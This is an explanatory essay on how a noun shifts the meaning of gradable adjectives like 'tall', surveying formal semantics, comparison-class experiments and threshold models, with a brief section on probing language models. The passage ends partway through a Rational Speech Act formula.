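# Tall men and tall buildings: how a noun changes what its modifier means, and whether language models handle it

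## Why "tall" picks out different things with different nouns

The height at which "tall" applies depends on the noun it modifies. A man of 200 cm is tall. The average American man aged 20 or over stands 69.0 inches (about 175 cm), according to the 2015–2018 figures in *Body Measurements*, from the CDC, the US public-health agency. In an older official table, *Height in centimeters for males 20 years and over*, which covers 7,943 American men from 1988 to 1994, only one man in twenty exceeded 187.7 cm. A building of 200 cm, however, would be the height of a low garden shed. The *Tall Building Criteria* of the Council on Vertical Urbanism, which awards the title of "World's Tallest Building", give a typical threshold for a tall building as 14 storeys or 50 metres, which is 25 times the man's height.

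In "tall building", "building" is the head noun and "tall" is its modifier. The extension of a word or phrase is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "building" is all buildings, and the extension of "tall building" is a smaller set of them. "Tall" is a gradable adjective, like "heavy" and "expensive", which means it comes in degrees and can take "very" or a comparative form ("taller"). The question is how people work out the extension of the phrase from its two words. Most work on meaning starts from the principle of compositionality, which Partee (2007) states in its usual form in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*: the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of the way the syntax combines them. If "tall" means the same thing in "tall man" and "tall building", we still need to explain why a height that makes a man tall is far too small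 to make a building tall.

Treating "tall men" as a set simplifies a little, because, as Hampton (2007) points out in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, there is arguably no precise height at which a man becomes tall. The noun also doesn't fully determine what counts as tall. The Council on Vertical Urbanism offers its 50 metres only as a rule of thumb and holds that no absolute definition exists. A 14-storey block may not count as tall in Chicago or Hong Kong, though it would stand well above its neighbours in a provincial European city. Proportion matters too, since a slender building can look tall at a modest height, and a high one with a huge footprint may not qualify.

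### Four kinds of adjective

Linguists sort adjectives by what a listener can conclude from them, or their entailments. One statement entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Looser tests, including many of those for computers, require only that the first make the second very likely.

If Floyd is a Canadian surgeon and also an arsonist, then he is a Canadian arsonist. The inference is valid because the extension of "Canadian surgeon" is the overlap of two sets, the Canadians and the surgeons, and whether Floyd is in the first set does not depend on the noun. An adjective that works this way is called intersective. Partee's other examples include "carnivorous", "blond" and "rectangular".

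A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but nobody would call it a small animal. This argument has the same form as Floyd's, but its conclusion is false. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) split the reasoning into three inferences. A red car is a car, a red car is a vehicle, and a red car is a red vehicle. All three hold for "red". For "small elephant", the first two hold, but the third fails because it applies the adjective to a wider category. Adjectives of this kind are called subsective, which means that the phrase always picks out some of the noun's instances, but the adjective does not carry over to another noun.

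"Skilful" fails the same test. Partee's example is Francis, a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin, possibly badly. The reason seems different, though. Surgery and the violin require different skills, whereas "small" always concerns size, and the noun changes only how small something must be to count. Partee, building on work by Hans Kamp in the 1970s, therefore suggests that "tall" and "small" are really intersective and merely depend on context. If Tom is a tall 14-year-old and a basketball player, it does not follow that he is a tall basketball player, but perhaps only because the standard for "tall" has changed between premise and conclusion. As evidence, she cites the linguist Muffy Siegel's observation that English speakers say "skilful *as* a surgeon" but "tall *for* an East Coast mountain". The phrase with "for" names a comparison class, the set of things against which the speaker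 is measuring.

Cinque disputes the reduction in *The Semantic Classification of Adjectives*. He holds that an adjective accompanying a noun may either modify it directly or come from a relative clause, as if one had said "a building that is tall". For direct modification, he argues, neither the "tall" type nor the "skilful" type can be reduced to intersection with a context-sensitive set. By the inference test alone, "tall" and "small" count as subsective.

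Two further kinds of adjective do not guarantee that the noun applies. Privative adjectives such as "fake" seem to rule the noun out, since a fake gun is, on the face of it, not a gun. Adjectives such as "alleged" leave the matter open, since an alleged thief may or may not be a thief. Partee calls these plain non-subsective, and "potential", "likely" and "disputed" belong with them. Potts's *Adjectives and semantic composition* defines the classes as relations between sets. Double brackets around an expression stand for its extension, A for the adjective and N for the noun.

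| Class | Relation between the sets | Example | What "x is an A N" entails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | ⟦A N⟧ = ⟦A⟧ ∩ ⟦N⟧ | Canadian surgeon | x is an N, and x is A alongside any other noun true of x |
| Subsective (and not intersective) | ⟦A N⟧ ⊆ ⟦N⟧ | small elephant | x is an N |
| Privative | ⟦A N⟧ ∩ ⟦N⟧ = ∅ | fake gun | x is not an N |
| Plain non-subsective | no relation that holds for every noun | alleged thief | neither that x is an N nor that x is not |

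Partee doubts that any adjectives belong in the privative row. If no fake gun were a gun, the question "Is that gun real or fake?" would have only one possible answer, and the "real" in "real gun" would never add anything. Yet people ask the question without any sense of contradiction. She also cites Polish, where a speaker can split an adjective from its noun and put one at each end of the sentence. According to data that Anita Nowak collected, the Polish words for "large", "skilful" and "counterfeit" all allow the split, but those for "alleged" and "potential" do not. This grouping makes much more sense if "counterfeit" is subsective than if it belongs beside "alleged", at the far end from "large". On Partee's account, a listener who hears "fake gun" first stretches "gun" to cover imitations too, and then picks out the imitations. The Polish evidence doesn't fit perfectly, because the word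 for "past" also splits and she has no settled explanation for it. Cinque takes the syntactic evidence to show that true privatives do exist. If Partee is right, however, some adjectives change what their noun covers, just as the noun changes what counts as tall.

### Why neither a list nor a fixed set will do

Speakers could not memorise the meaning of every adjective-noun pair, such as "tall man" and "tall building", as a separate fact. A thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns make ten million pairs, even before counting phrases with two adjectives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the general point that people can use too many expressions for memorisation to account for them. People also understand pairs they have never met. Someone who has never heard the phrase "tall lectern" has a fair idea of what would count as one.

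This ability is the main evidence for compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) divides it into productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to understand many new expressions on first encountering them. Systematicity means that people who understand some expressions can also understand certain others. For example, a person who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake". Both are easy to explain if people know what the parts mean and a rule for combining them.

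The simplest rule for combining "tall" with a noun would take one fixed set of tall things and intersect it with the set of men or the set of buildings. Anything taller than a member of that set would also have to be in it. If a 200 cm man is in the set, so is every bungalow, and almost every building counts as tall. If the cut-off is raised to 50 metres to suit buildings, no man counts as tall. No height in between works for both. So what people know about "tall" must give different cut-offs for different nouns, including nouns they have never heard it with.

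The way "tall" varies with its noun does not quite refute compositionality, nor does compositionality quite explain it, because the answer depends on what counts as part of a word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from chess notation. "Nb5" means that a knight moves to the square b5, but it leaves out where the knight came from. Anyone who has followed the game knows which knight it was, so players can read any number of new games even though the symbols alone do not fix the move. One could conclude that a system can be productive without being compositional. One could equally say that the meaning of "N" has a gap, which the state of the game fills, and that the notation is compositional once that gap counts as part of the meaning. The same choice arises with "tall", where the missing information is what the thing is being compared with.

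Formal results also show how little the principle of compositionality rules out. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that if a language's expressions can be listed mechanically, any assignment of meanings to them can be made compositional by replacing the grammatical rules. Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that much the same can be done by replacing the words' meanings with new ones from which the old can be recovered. The substance of a theory therefore lies in the meanings it gives to "tall" and to the noun. In one family of theories, "tall" means exceeding a threshold height, which depends on context or on how heights are distributed among things of that kind.

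Another family of approaches starts from the noun. A prototype is a mental summary of a concept's typical features, weighted by importance, and on this approach the modifier changes the summary. Typicality differs from membership. Hampton and Jönsson observe in *Typicality and Compositionality* that robins are more typical birds than ostriches, though both are indisputably birds. An extension alone, the set of things a noun applies to, would not capture this difference because it includes both.

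### What a language model is, and how to test one

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It writes by repeatedly predicting and adding a word. Its developers train it on far more text than any person could read, which sets the numbers it uses to make predictions. The program first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. At this point "tall" has the same vector wherever it occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector at every position using vectors at other positions, so the results depend on the surrounding words. These intermediate vectors are called internal states, or hidden states. In the models behind most current chatbots, each position can use only information from itself and earlier positions, so the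 state at "tall" cannot reflect whether "man" or "building" follows. The noun is the first position where the model can combine the two words.

Language models bear on the argument about composition because they, too, handle sentences that were not in their training text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if they do this without anything like a rule for building a phrase's meaning from its parts, then productivity and systematicity are weaker evidence for such a rule than they seemed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leans the other way, suggesting that modern models seem, at least in some instances, to have picked up a partial compositional analysis just by learning to imitate text. "Tall building" is a useful test because the model must combine a word's meaning with a fact about the world to get the right answer.

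Researchers test models in two main ways. They can ask a model questions, such as whether "small elephant" entails "small animal", and mark the answers. They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to two continuations, one affirming the entailment and the other denying it. Dhar and colleagues used both methods. *Is a 204 cm Man Tall or Small?* (Narisawa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2013) argued that a program that judges entailments needs "numerical common sense", the ability to infer whether a number is large, small or normal for its context. Answers are imperfect evidence. A model's reply may change with the wording of the question, which is why Dhar and colleagues averaged over different set-ups. A correct reply about a common phrase may also come from memory.

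The other method, probing, examines the model's internal states instead of its answers. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those states to see whether they carry some piece of information. Dhar and colleagues recorded the states at every fifth layer while the model processed an entailment question, then trained a linear classifier, which only weights and adds up the numbers in a state, to predict the correct label. If such a probe beats chance, the states contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it to produce an answer, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether it does, a researcher has to intervene, for example by replacing a state with one from a different sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

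## One meaning for "tall", with a threshold set by context

According to the standard account in formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to describe meaning, "tall" has the same meaning with every noun. It applies to anything whose height exceeds a threshold, and only the threshold changes. Men and buildings have different thresholds because speakers usually compare men with men and buildings with buildings.

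### The rule, and the case for a single "tall"

For a thing x and a comparison class C, the rule is:

"x is tall" is true if and only if height(x) > θ(C)

Here height(x) is the height of x, and θ(C), pronounced "theta of C", is the threshold for the class C. The table below applies the rule four times. The 50-metre threshold for buildings is the Council on Vertical Urbanism's rule of thumb, and the two thresholds for men are only illustrative.

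| x | height(x) | C | θ(C) | "x is tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 200 cm | American men | 185 cm | true |
| the same man | 200 cm | professional basketball players | 208 cm | false |
| a garden shed | 200 cm | buildings | 5,000 cm | false |
| an office block | 6,000 cm | buildings | 5,000 cm | true |

Something is then a tall building if it is a building and its height is above θ(C). Once C is fixed, the tall buildings are the intersection of two sets, which is why Partee can count "tall" as intersective after all. "Small elephant" works the same way with the inequality reversed. A small elephant's size is below the threshold for elephants but far above the threshold for animals.

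One reason to think "tall" has a single meaning is a test for ambiguity that Kennedy and McNally (2008), in *Color, Context, and Compositionality*, take from linguists of the 1970s. The words "and so is" force the second half of a sentence to reuse the meaning of the first. "That building is a bank, and so is that grassy slope" sounds odd because "bank" has two meanings. But "That building is large, and so are its bricks" sounds normal, even though a large brick is tiny compared with a building. "That man is tall, and so is that skyscraper" is just as acceptable.

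Comparisons between different kinds of thing also suggest that "tall" has one meaning. "The door is taller than the man" is an ordinary sentence, which would be hard to explain if "tall" meant something different for doors and men. "The lemon is sharper than the knife" only works as a pun, because "sharp" means one thing for lemons and another for knives.

### Starting from vagueness or from degrees

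Linguists who accept something like this rule disagree about which part of it is basic. *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types* (Brasoveanu and Rett, 2017) describes the contrast behind this disagreement. "John is tall" conveys that John's height exceeds the threshold, but "John is 5 ft tall" and "John is taller than Sue" do not, since a speaker can add "although he is not tall" to either without contradiction. Ewan Klein pointed out in 1980 that something must remove the threshold in "taller than Sue" if it is part of the meaning of "tall", and something must add it in "John is tall" if it isn't.

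Hans Kamp (1975) and Klein (1980) treat the plain adjective as vague and define the comparative in terms of it. For Kamp, "tall" is true of some people, false of others and undecided for those in between. Drawing a line somewhere in the undecided region makes the word precise, and many places for the line are acceptable. Anne is taller than Ben if every line that makes Ben tall also makes Anne tall, and at least one makes Anne tall but not Ben. This is a problem when both are plainly tall, because every acceptable line then puts them on the same side.

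Klein avoids this problem by varying the comparison class instead of the threshold. In this definition, which doesn't use heights in centimetres, Anne is taller than Ben if there is some class in which she counts as tall and he does not. If Anne is 220 cm and Ben is 215 cm, the class containing just the two of them is enough. Klein also has to require that no class reverses the order, so that Ben never counts as tall where Anne doesn't.

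Max Cresswell (1976) and Christopher Kennedy (2007) take heights as basic. For Cresswell, "tall" expresses a relation between a thing and a degree, here a height. In "5 ft tall", the measurement supplies the degree, and in "John is taller than Sue", the comparative relates John's degree to Sue's. No spoken word does this in "John is tall", so these theories posit a silent element, usually written POS, for the "positive" or plain form of the adjective. With POS added, the sentence means that John is tall to a degree that meets the standard for tallness in the context. Kennedy treats "tall" as the function height(x), and POS compares that height with the threshold.

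A theory without degrees needs a good deal of extra machinery to interpret "two metres tall", "twice as tall" or "the table is longer than the door is wide". These are straightforward if adjectives involve measurements, but a theory with degrees has to add a new kind of object and a word that nobody pronounces. Brasoveanu and Rett note that linguists even disagree about whether a theory with silent words is strictly compositional.

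The facts are also more complicated than Klein's contrast suggests. "John is as tall as Sue" leaves open whether either is tall, but "John is as short as Sue" conveys that Sue is short. This is a problem for both families of theory, which predicted that the threshold would disappear whenever a measurement or a comparison was present. In Brasoveanu and Rett's experiments on such sentences, participants were even willing to infer from "Sue is taller than Bill" that Sue is tall, which the theoretical literature had ruled out. Brasoveanu and Rett conclude that the inference sometimes depends on what listeners read into a remark, and that it comes in degrees. These findings don't affect the verdicts on the man and the building, where the two approaches agree.

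A theory of this kind also does not establish that people consult a mental measuring scale when they hear "tall". One psychological hypothesis is that size adjectives draw on a general magnitude system that the mind also uses for quantities such as numbers. *Processing symbolic magnitude information conveyed by number words and by scalar adjectives* (2021) tested this by having people retrieve an adjective's meaning while judging physical size, and looking for interference between the two tasks. The data did not support the hypothesis. However, participants saw the adjectives without a noun or a sentence, so they had no comparison class and no particular height to compute.

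### Tall, full and straight

A full glass and a full stadium hold very different amounts, but each is as full as it can be, so "full" does not shift between them as "tall" shifts between men and buildings. Kennedy and McNally explain such differences in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005) by classifying gradable adjectives according to the shape of their scales. A scale is closed if it has an end point and open if it does not. Fullness and straightness have a maximum, but height does not.

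Adjectives such as "tall", "big" and "expensive" are called relative because their threshold depends on context. Absolute adjectives have a threshold set by the scale itself. For "full" and "straight", it is the top of the scale. For "bent" and "spotted", it is the bottom, so a rod with any bend is bent and a shirt with a few spots is spotted.

If there are two short rods on a table and someone asks for "the long one", the listener hands over the longer one, adjusting the threshold so that exactly one rod counts as long. If there are two partly filled glasses and someone asks for "the full one", the listener can't adjust the threshold in the same way, and the natural answer is that neither is full. In *Shifting Standards*, Syrett, Bradley and colleagues found that children already treat the two kinds of adjective differently. The children shifted the standard for "big" and "long" to suit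 the context but did not do so for "spotted", though their responses to "full" were not entirely like those of adults.

Absolute adjectives also have a sharper boundary. People call a theatre full when three seats are empty, but if pressed they will usually concede that it was not completely full. Someone who calls a man of 183 cm tall has no similar concession to make. The boundary of "tall" is blurry because the word is tolerant, which van Rooij's *Vagueness and linguistics* defines as being insensitive to small changes in the things it describes. If a man of 200 cm is tall, surely so is a man one millimetre shorter. Yet 500 such steps lead to a man of 150 cm, whom hardly anyone would call tall. This is a version of the ancient sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand loses one grain at a time.

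The rule height(x) > θ(C) looks too precise for a word like "tall", because it makes a single millimetre decisive. One way to avoid this is Kamp's idea that many thresholds are acceptable. A borderline man is then above some of them and below others, and no single millimetre separates clearly tall from clearly not tall. Kennedy's explanation is that a tall thing has to stand out in height from the things around it or from others of its kind. Two men who differ by a millimetre are so alike that it would be strange to say that only one of them stands out. An adjective like "full" doesn't depend on standing out, because the end of its scale is a natural boundary.

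### How listeners choose the comparison class

So far the noun has supplied the comparison class, so a tall man is compared with men and a tall building with buildings. Early versions of the theory, including Kamp's and Cresswell's, worked this way. But the noun doesn't always supply the comparison class, as Manfred Bierwisch and Kennedy have pointed out. A rich chief executive of a Fortune 500 company need not be rich compared with other such executives.

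*Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference* (Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2020) tested when listeners take the comparison class from the noun. A Great Dane of normal size is big for a dog but not big for a Great Dane. A speaker who calls it "big" could mean either, and the structure of the sentence may show which. In "That's a big Great Dane", the listener already knows which animal the speaker means, so the most likely reason for naming the breed is to say what the dog is big *for*. In "That Great Dane is big", the speaker may name the breed only to identify the animal. The researchers predicted that listeners would rely less on the noun in the second sentence.

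The materials were pictures of dogs, birds, fish, flowers and trees. Each target was a typical member of a kind that is large or small for its category, such as a Great Dane, a pug, a goldfish or a redwood. The sentences used either the narrow name ("Great Dane") or the everyday one ("dog"), and the adjective always matched the size people expect of that kind, so Great Danes were called "big" and goldfish "small". All participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had US internet addresses.

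In the first experiment, 80 people remained after the researchers had excluded 33 for reasons such as a native language other than English or failed comprehension checks. They saw a group of assorted dogs, then the target, and rated on sliders how well two sentences described it. They liked "That's a big Great Dane" much less than "That Great Dane is big", whereas "dog" did not suffer in this way from being placed after the adjective. The estimate for this interaction between noun and sentence structure was −4.01, with a 95% credible interval from −5.84 to −2.18. (Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, and zero would mean no effect.)

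In the second experiment, 190 people (after 52 exclusions) filled in the blank in either "That ___ is big" or "That's a big ___". Those with the blank at the end were more likely to write "dog" than "Great Dane" (estimate 2.25, interval 0.74 to 4.01). This fits the first result, since "That's a big Great Dane" would suggest that the dog was big for its breed, which it was not.

The third experiment measured the comparison class directly, with 200 people after 45 were excluded. Participants first saw either a mixed group of dogs or a group of Great Danes. A friend then ahead of them commented on another dog, pictured too far away for its size to be a clue, and participants completed the sentence "It is big relative to other ___". The friend called the dog a "dog", a "Great Dane" or the neutral "one", in either sentence structure. If the noun alone fixed the comparison class, the surrounding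 animals would have made no difference to the answers.

For the same sentence, people answered "dogs" much more often when the group was mixed than when it was all Great Danes (estimate 1.88, interval 1.49 to 2.31). The noun mattered about as much (2.01, interval 1.37 to 2.71), even in "That Great Dane is big", where "big" does not directly modify it. In a mixed group, most people who heard "That's a big Great Dane" still took it to mean big for a dog.

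The predicted effect of sentence structure was much smaller. "Great Dane" pulled answers towards the breed more strongly when it followed "big", but the estimate of 0.47 had an interval from 0.02 to 0.95, which only just excludes zero. When the researchers compared each noun with the neutral "one", they found a 90.0% probability that structure changed the effect of the narrow name in the predicted direction, but only 65.5% for the everyday name. They attributed the lower figure to the fact that "dog" doesn't help pick out an animal among dogs, wherever it stands in the sentence. In these sentences, the noun also comes after the adjective exactly when the adjective modifies it, so the study cannot separate the two. A sentence like "That big Great Dane is my favourite" could, because there the adjective modifies a noun that helps pick out the dog.

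The results count against the rule that C is always the set of things the noun names. The formula height(x) > θ(C) can still hold, but much then depends on how C is chosen. Tessler and Goodman (2022) propose that listeners choose C by considering what would be remarkable enough for a speaker to mention. On a January day, "it's warm" most naturally means warm for winter, because a day warm by the standards of the whole year would be very unusual. Tessler and Goodman found that two of the main influences on the choice were how often people use a category's name and a preference for everyday categories like "dog".

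The threshold for "tall" can vary even when the comparison class stays the same, as the philosopher Delia Graff Fara observed in 2000. A coach choosing a basketball team and a teacher looking for someone to reach a shelf may set different thresholds for the same group of 14-year-olds. Context therefore has to supply the speaker's purposes as well as a comparison class.

### Skilful surgeons

"Skilful" seems to need more than a threshold because, as the violin-playing surgeon Francis showed, it concerns different skills with different nouns. Zoltán Szabó's reply, in *Adjectives in context* (2001), is to give such adjectives a second gap for context to fill. Besides a comparison class, "skilful" requires a respect in which someone is skilful. If r is that respect, the rule becomes:

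"x is skilful" is true if and only if skill(x, r) > θ(C)

With "surgeon", r will usually be surgery, but the noun need not decide this. If a hospital is forming a string quartet from its staff, "skilful" in "we need a skilful surgeon for the second violin part" can mean skilful at playing the violin. We would expect this flexibility if context supplies r and the noun is only the best clue to it.

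Richard Larson proposed a different remedy in the late 1990s for phrases like "beautiful dancer". The noun "dancer" introduces both a person and the activity of dancing, and "beautiful" can describe either one without changing its meaning. Oleg can be a beautiful dancer even if he is ugly, because his dancing is beautiful. Both proposals keep the adjective's meaning constant, but only by adding structure that "tall" does not obviously need.

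### Painted leaves

The philosopher of language Charles Travis raised a more far-reaching objection in a 1997 paper, which Kennedy and McNally quote. Pia's Japanese maple has russet leaves. Believing that leaves should be green, she paints them green and says, truly, that the leaves are green now. Then a botanist friend phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia offers hers, saying "The leaves are green," and this time her statement is false. The leaves have not changed between the two remarks, and their colour is not close to a borderline case of green. Travis concludes that the meanings of words and the way they combine place some conditions on when a sentence is true, but never determine whether it is true.

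Rothschild and Segal, in *Indexical Predicates*, give a similar example. A greengrocer points to a watermelon with green skin and red flesh and says "It's red", to distinguish it from the yellow-fleshed kind. An artist painting a still life points to the same melon, next to a red apple, and says "It's not red". Both seem to be right. Their paper presents the problem as four assumptions that can't all be true: that such sentences change their truth value with context, that a whole gets its meaning from its parts and syntax, that meanings are extensions, and that the extensions of the parts stay the same across contexts.

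Some philosophers drop the first assumption and insist that the truth value never changes. Mark Sainsbury argued in 2001 that both of Pia's remarks are true and that the second only seems false. Kennedy and McNally found this hard to accept, as did every native speaker they consulted. In experiments by Nat Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla (2013), ordinary speakers' judgments also agreed with Travis's in at least some cases of this kind. Philosophers who accept these judgments give up the last assumption or find an ambiguity.

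Szabó treats "green" much as he treats "skilful". The word has one gap for a comparison class and another for the part of the object that has to be green. When Pia admires her tree, that part is the surface of the leaves, and when she talks to the botanist, it is the leaf all the way through. This account works well for the watermelon, but Kennedy and McNally give a counterexample for the leaves. If Pia soaked them in a dye that turned them green throughout, the botanist could still complain, although every part would be the right colour.

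Rothschild and Segal do without a separate gap for parts and compare "red" itself to "I" or "that". The extension of "I" changes with the speaker, and nobody takes this as a threat to compositionality. On their view, "red" likewise has one extension at the greengrocer's and another in the studio, and within each context the words combine by the usual rules. The dyed leaves are not a problem, since they can fail to be green by the botanist's standards. They say the approach might extend to "tall", but do not commit to this.

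Kennedy and McNally object that such freedom allows meanings that colour words do not have. If two leaves are exactly the same green, one painted and one natural, a speaker can say that the natural leaf is green and the painted one isn't. It is much harder to say that the painted leaf is green and the natural one isn't, meaning only that someone has painted the first. If context could give "green" any extension, both should be possible. Rothschild replied that an artist who has painted paper leaves to match real ones, and needs to sort a mixed pile, might call only the painted ones green. Kennedy and McNally do not fully share his judgment, but they note that if the example works, it is because the artist is classifying the leaves.

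Their own answer, based on classification, is that "green" is ambiguous. One sense describes how something looks and comes in degrees. The other sorts things into kinds by a colour that goes with some further property, and does not come in degrees. In this second sense, the botanist's green leaves are those from a plant that grows green leaves, and a blue pen is one that writes in blue. If a friend hands over a "blue" pen that turns out to contain black ink, it would be bizarre to ask for a bluer one. Likewise, the botanist cannot reject Pia's leaves by saying that the natural ones are greener. People who say "greener", "too green" or "not green enough" are talking about the visible colour, whether or not it came from paint.

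Hansen suggested an exception in which Pia cuts up a painted leaf and a natural one, mixes the pieces and glues them back into two leaves. She might then call one leaf "greener" because it has more natural pieces. Kennedy and McNally accept the judgment but argue that the degrees come from the proportion of naturally green pieces in the leaf, not from "green" itself, since each piece is either naturally green or not.

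Travis had anticipated an appeal to ambiguity and demanded to know exactly how many meanings there were. Kennedy and McNally give colour adjectives one sense for sorting and one for appearance. They divide the second into two, one measuring how much of a thing has the colour ("half green") and the other how close the colour is to an ideal green ("somewhat green"). The "and so is" test supports them. Suppose one traffic signal has a black body and a glowing red light, while another has a red body and a glowing green light. "This signal is red, and so is that one" sounds as wrong as the sentence about the bank. "Tall" behaves differently, as the example of the man and the skyscraper showed, so its dependence on context gives no reason to divide it into several senses.

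Kennedy and McNally's answer still depends on context. The sorting sense leaves a further property to be filled in, and that property differs between leaves and pens. They acknowledge some affinity on this point with Rothschild and Segal, who regard it as a matter for psychology how a listener works out what counts as red on a given occasion. The rule for "tall" has a similar gap. It determines what follows from a comparison class and a threshold, but it gives no method for getting from the class to a number of centimetres.

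## A threshold inferred from the spread of sizes

People could get from a comparison class to a threshold in centimetres by using what they know about the sizes of its members. Anyone who has seen plenty of men and buildings has a rough idea of how the heights of each vary, and could set a threshold for each without having learned the two thresholds separately. On this view, "tall" comes with a procedure that takes a spread of sizes and returns a threshold, though researchers disagree about what the procedure is.

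### Tall pimwits

A child may pick out the tall trees correctly only because adults have called those trees tall. To rule this out, Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, used a noun the children had never heard. Their "pimwits" were nine pink cylinders with faces and foam hair, from 1 to 9 inches high in one-inch steps. Sixteen four-year-olds touched every pimwit in a jumbled row and then moved "the tall pimwits" into a red circle. In a separate trial, they did the same with "the short pimwits". The shortest pimwit that each child called tall averaged 7.19 inches, and the tallest that each child called short averaged 3.19.

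Barner and Snedeker then showed 32 other children the same row with four more pimwits. For half the children, the added pimwits were small (0.5 to 2 inches), which lowered the row's average height from 5 to 3.85 inches. For the other half, they were large (8 to 9.5 inches), which raised it to 6.15 inches. The cut-off for "tall" fell to 5.44 inches in the first group and rose to 8.44 inches in the second. Going by these average cut-offs, a 6-inch pimwit is not tall in the original row but becomes tall when four small ones join the row.

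The name of the small extras affected the cut-off more than their appearance did. Another 16 children saw small extras that were silver, dotted and shaped like dumb-bells, and heard the experimenter call them "tulvers". Their cut-off for tall pimwits was 6.89 inches, not reliably different from the original 7.19. When a last group of 16 heard the same silver objects called pimwits, the cut-off dropped to 5.69. The noun therefore supplied the comparison class in this task, although adults in the Great Dane experiments by Tessler and colleagues also took account of the animals nearby.

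The results for "short" were messier. Large extras did not reliably raise its cut-off above the original 3.19 inches, and calling the silver objects pimwits did not lower it. Of the 80 children in the four experiments, 21 did not call the shortest object short, and some insisted that it was "small" or "little" instead. These 21 may not yet have mastered the word, or a very low pimwit may be too squat to count as either tall or short, much as people don't call a pebble short.

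### Testing simple rules

Barner and Snedeker did not commit to a particular statistic. One candidate is the average, which the linguist Manfred Bierwisch had discussed in 1989, but that threshold would make about half of all men tall. A stricter rule adds one standard deviation, a measure of how far members of a group typically lie from their average. For men who average 176 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, this gives a sensible threshold of 183 cm.

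This method works less well for a town with nine houses of 8 m and one tower of 200 m. The average height is 27.2 m and the standard deviation is 57.6 m, so the threshold is about 85 m. A new 40 m block would not count as tall, although it would be five times as high as every house. The threshold is so high because the tower raises both the average and the standard deviation.

*How Tall Is Tall?* (Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues, 2009) compared nine models with people's judgments. Each of 181 adults saw one set of rectangular "pimwits" in shuffled order and picked out the tall ones. The heights in a set were spread evenly, bunched in one or two groups, or skewed. The researchers tuned each model's settings for the best overall fit. They also let most of the thresholds vary a little at random, so that the predicted chance of "tall" rose smoothly with height. They then measured the average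 gap between that chance and the share of people who had picked the item, with 0 being a perfect match. The table leaves out two variants that count each height only once.

| Rule | What counts as tall | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | anything above average + k × standard deviation | 0.094 |
| Range | anything above maximum − k × (maximum − minimum) | 0.098 |
| Clusters | anything in the same group as the tallest item | 0.098 |
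| Percentage | the tallest k per cent of the items | 0.124 |
| Number | the tallest k items | 0.181 |
| Largest gap | everything above the widest gap in heights | 0.251 |
| Fixed height | anything above k, whatever the set | 0.283 |

The percentage rule came fairly close on average, but it picked out far too many items in some sets and far too few in others, so no value of k would fix it. The cluster model is the most elaborate of the seven. It divides the items into groups of similar height in many different ways, weights each division by its probability, and adds up the probability that an item is in the same group as the tallest. The shortest item must always be in a different group from the tallest.

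To separate the three leading models, Schmidt and colleagues designed six more sets, half of which had a middle group that people found hard to classify, and had another 107 adults judge them. The standard-deviation rule had fit the earlier sets best with k at 0.4, but at that value it classified the whole middle group as certainly tall, while people were unsure. Raising k to 1.0 fixed this but worsened the fit to the earlier sets. The range rule needed almost no adjustment, with a best k of 27% for the new sets and 29% overall. The cluster model was equally stable, and the data did not show which of the two was better.

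However, the range rule doesn't suit either example from earlier in this section. In the town, it puts the threshold at 200 − 0.29 × 192, or about 144 m, so the 40 m block falls even further short. For a group of men between 150 and 200 cm, it gives a reasonable 185.5 cm, but if one man of 230 cm joins them, the threshold jumps to nearly 207 cm. A rule that depends on the two most extreme members is more plausible when people can see the whole set than when they are thinking about men in general.

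The children's pimwits are a further test of the rules. For each of the three rows, the next table gives the height, in inches, of the shortest object that counts as tall under each of four rules.

| | Original nine | With small extras | With large extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's average | 7.19 | 5.44 | 8.44 |
| Above average | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Average + 0.4 standard deviations | 7 | 5 | 8 |
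| Tallest third | 7 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Top 29% of the range | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The small extras hardly change the range, lowering its bottom end only from 1 inch to half an inch, so the range rule predicts no change in the second column, where the children's cut-off fell by 1.75 inches. The standard-deviation rule and the tallest third come much closer, but the adults' judgments count against both. Schmidt and colleagues raise the possibility that children use a different rule from adults. It is also possible that people use none of these formulas, and that each only approximates what they do for some sets.

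### Inferring the height and the threshold together

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed in 2013 that listeners infer the threshold by considering why a speaker would say "tall". If nearly every man exceeded the threshold, a listener would learn almost nothing from "he's tall". The remark would be very informative if hardly any man did, but it would almost never be true. A listener can therefore expect the threshold to lie between these extremes, even without a rule that sets it.

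Their model is a Rational Speech Act model, a type that treats conversation as two people reasoning about each other. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps. The model starts from P(h), the probability that a member of the comparison class has height h, which represents what the listener knows about the spread of sizes before anyone speaks.

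In the first step, an imaginary literal listener already knows the threshold θ. On hearing "tall", this listener rules out every height that does not exceed θ and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

L₀(h | "tall", θ) = P(h) / P(height > θ) if h > θ, and 0 otherwise

The upright bar means "given". In the second step, a speaker who knows the man's height chooses between saying "tall" and saying nothing. The speaker wants the literal listener to give a high probability to the true height, but speaking takes some effort:

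S₁("tall" | h, θ) ∝ exp(λ × [ln L₀(h | "tall", θ) − cost])

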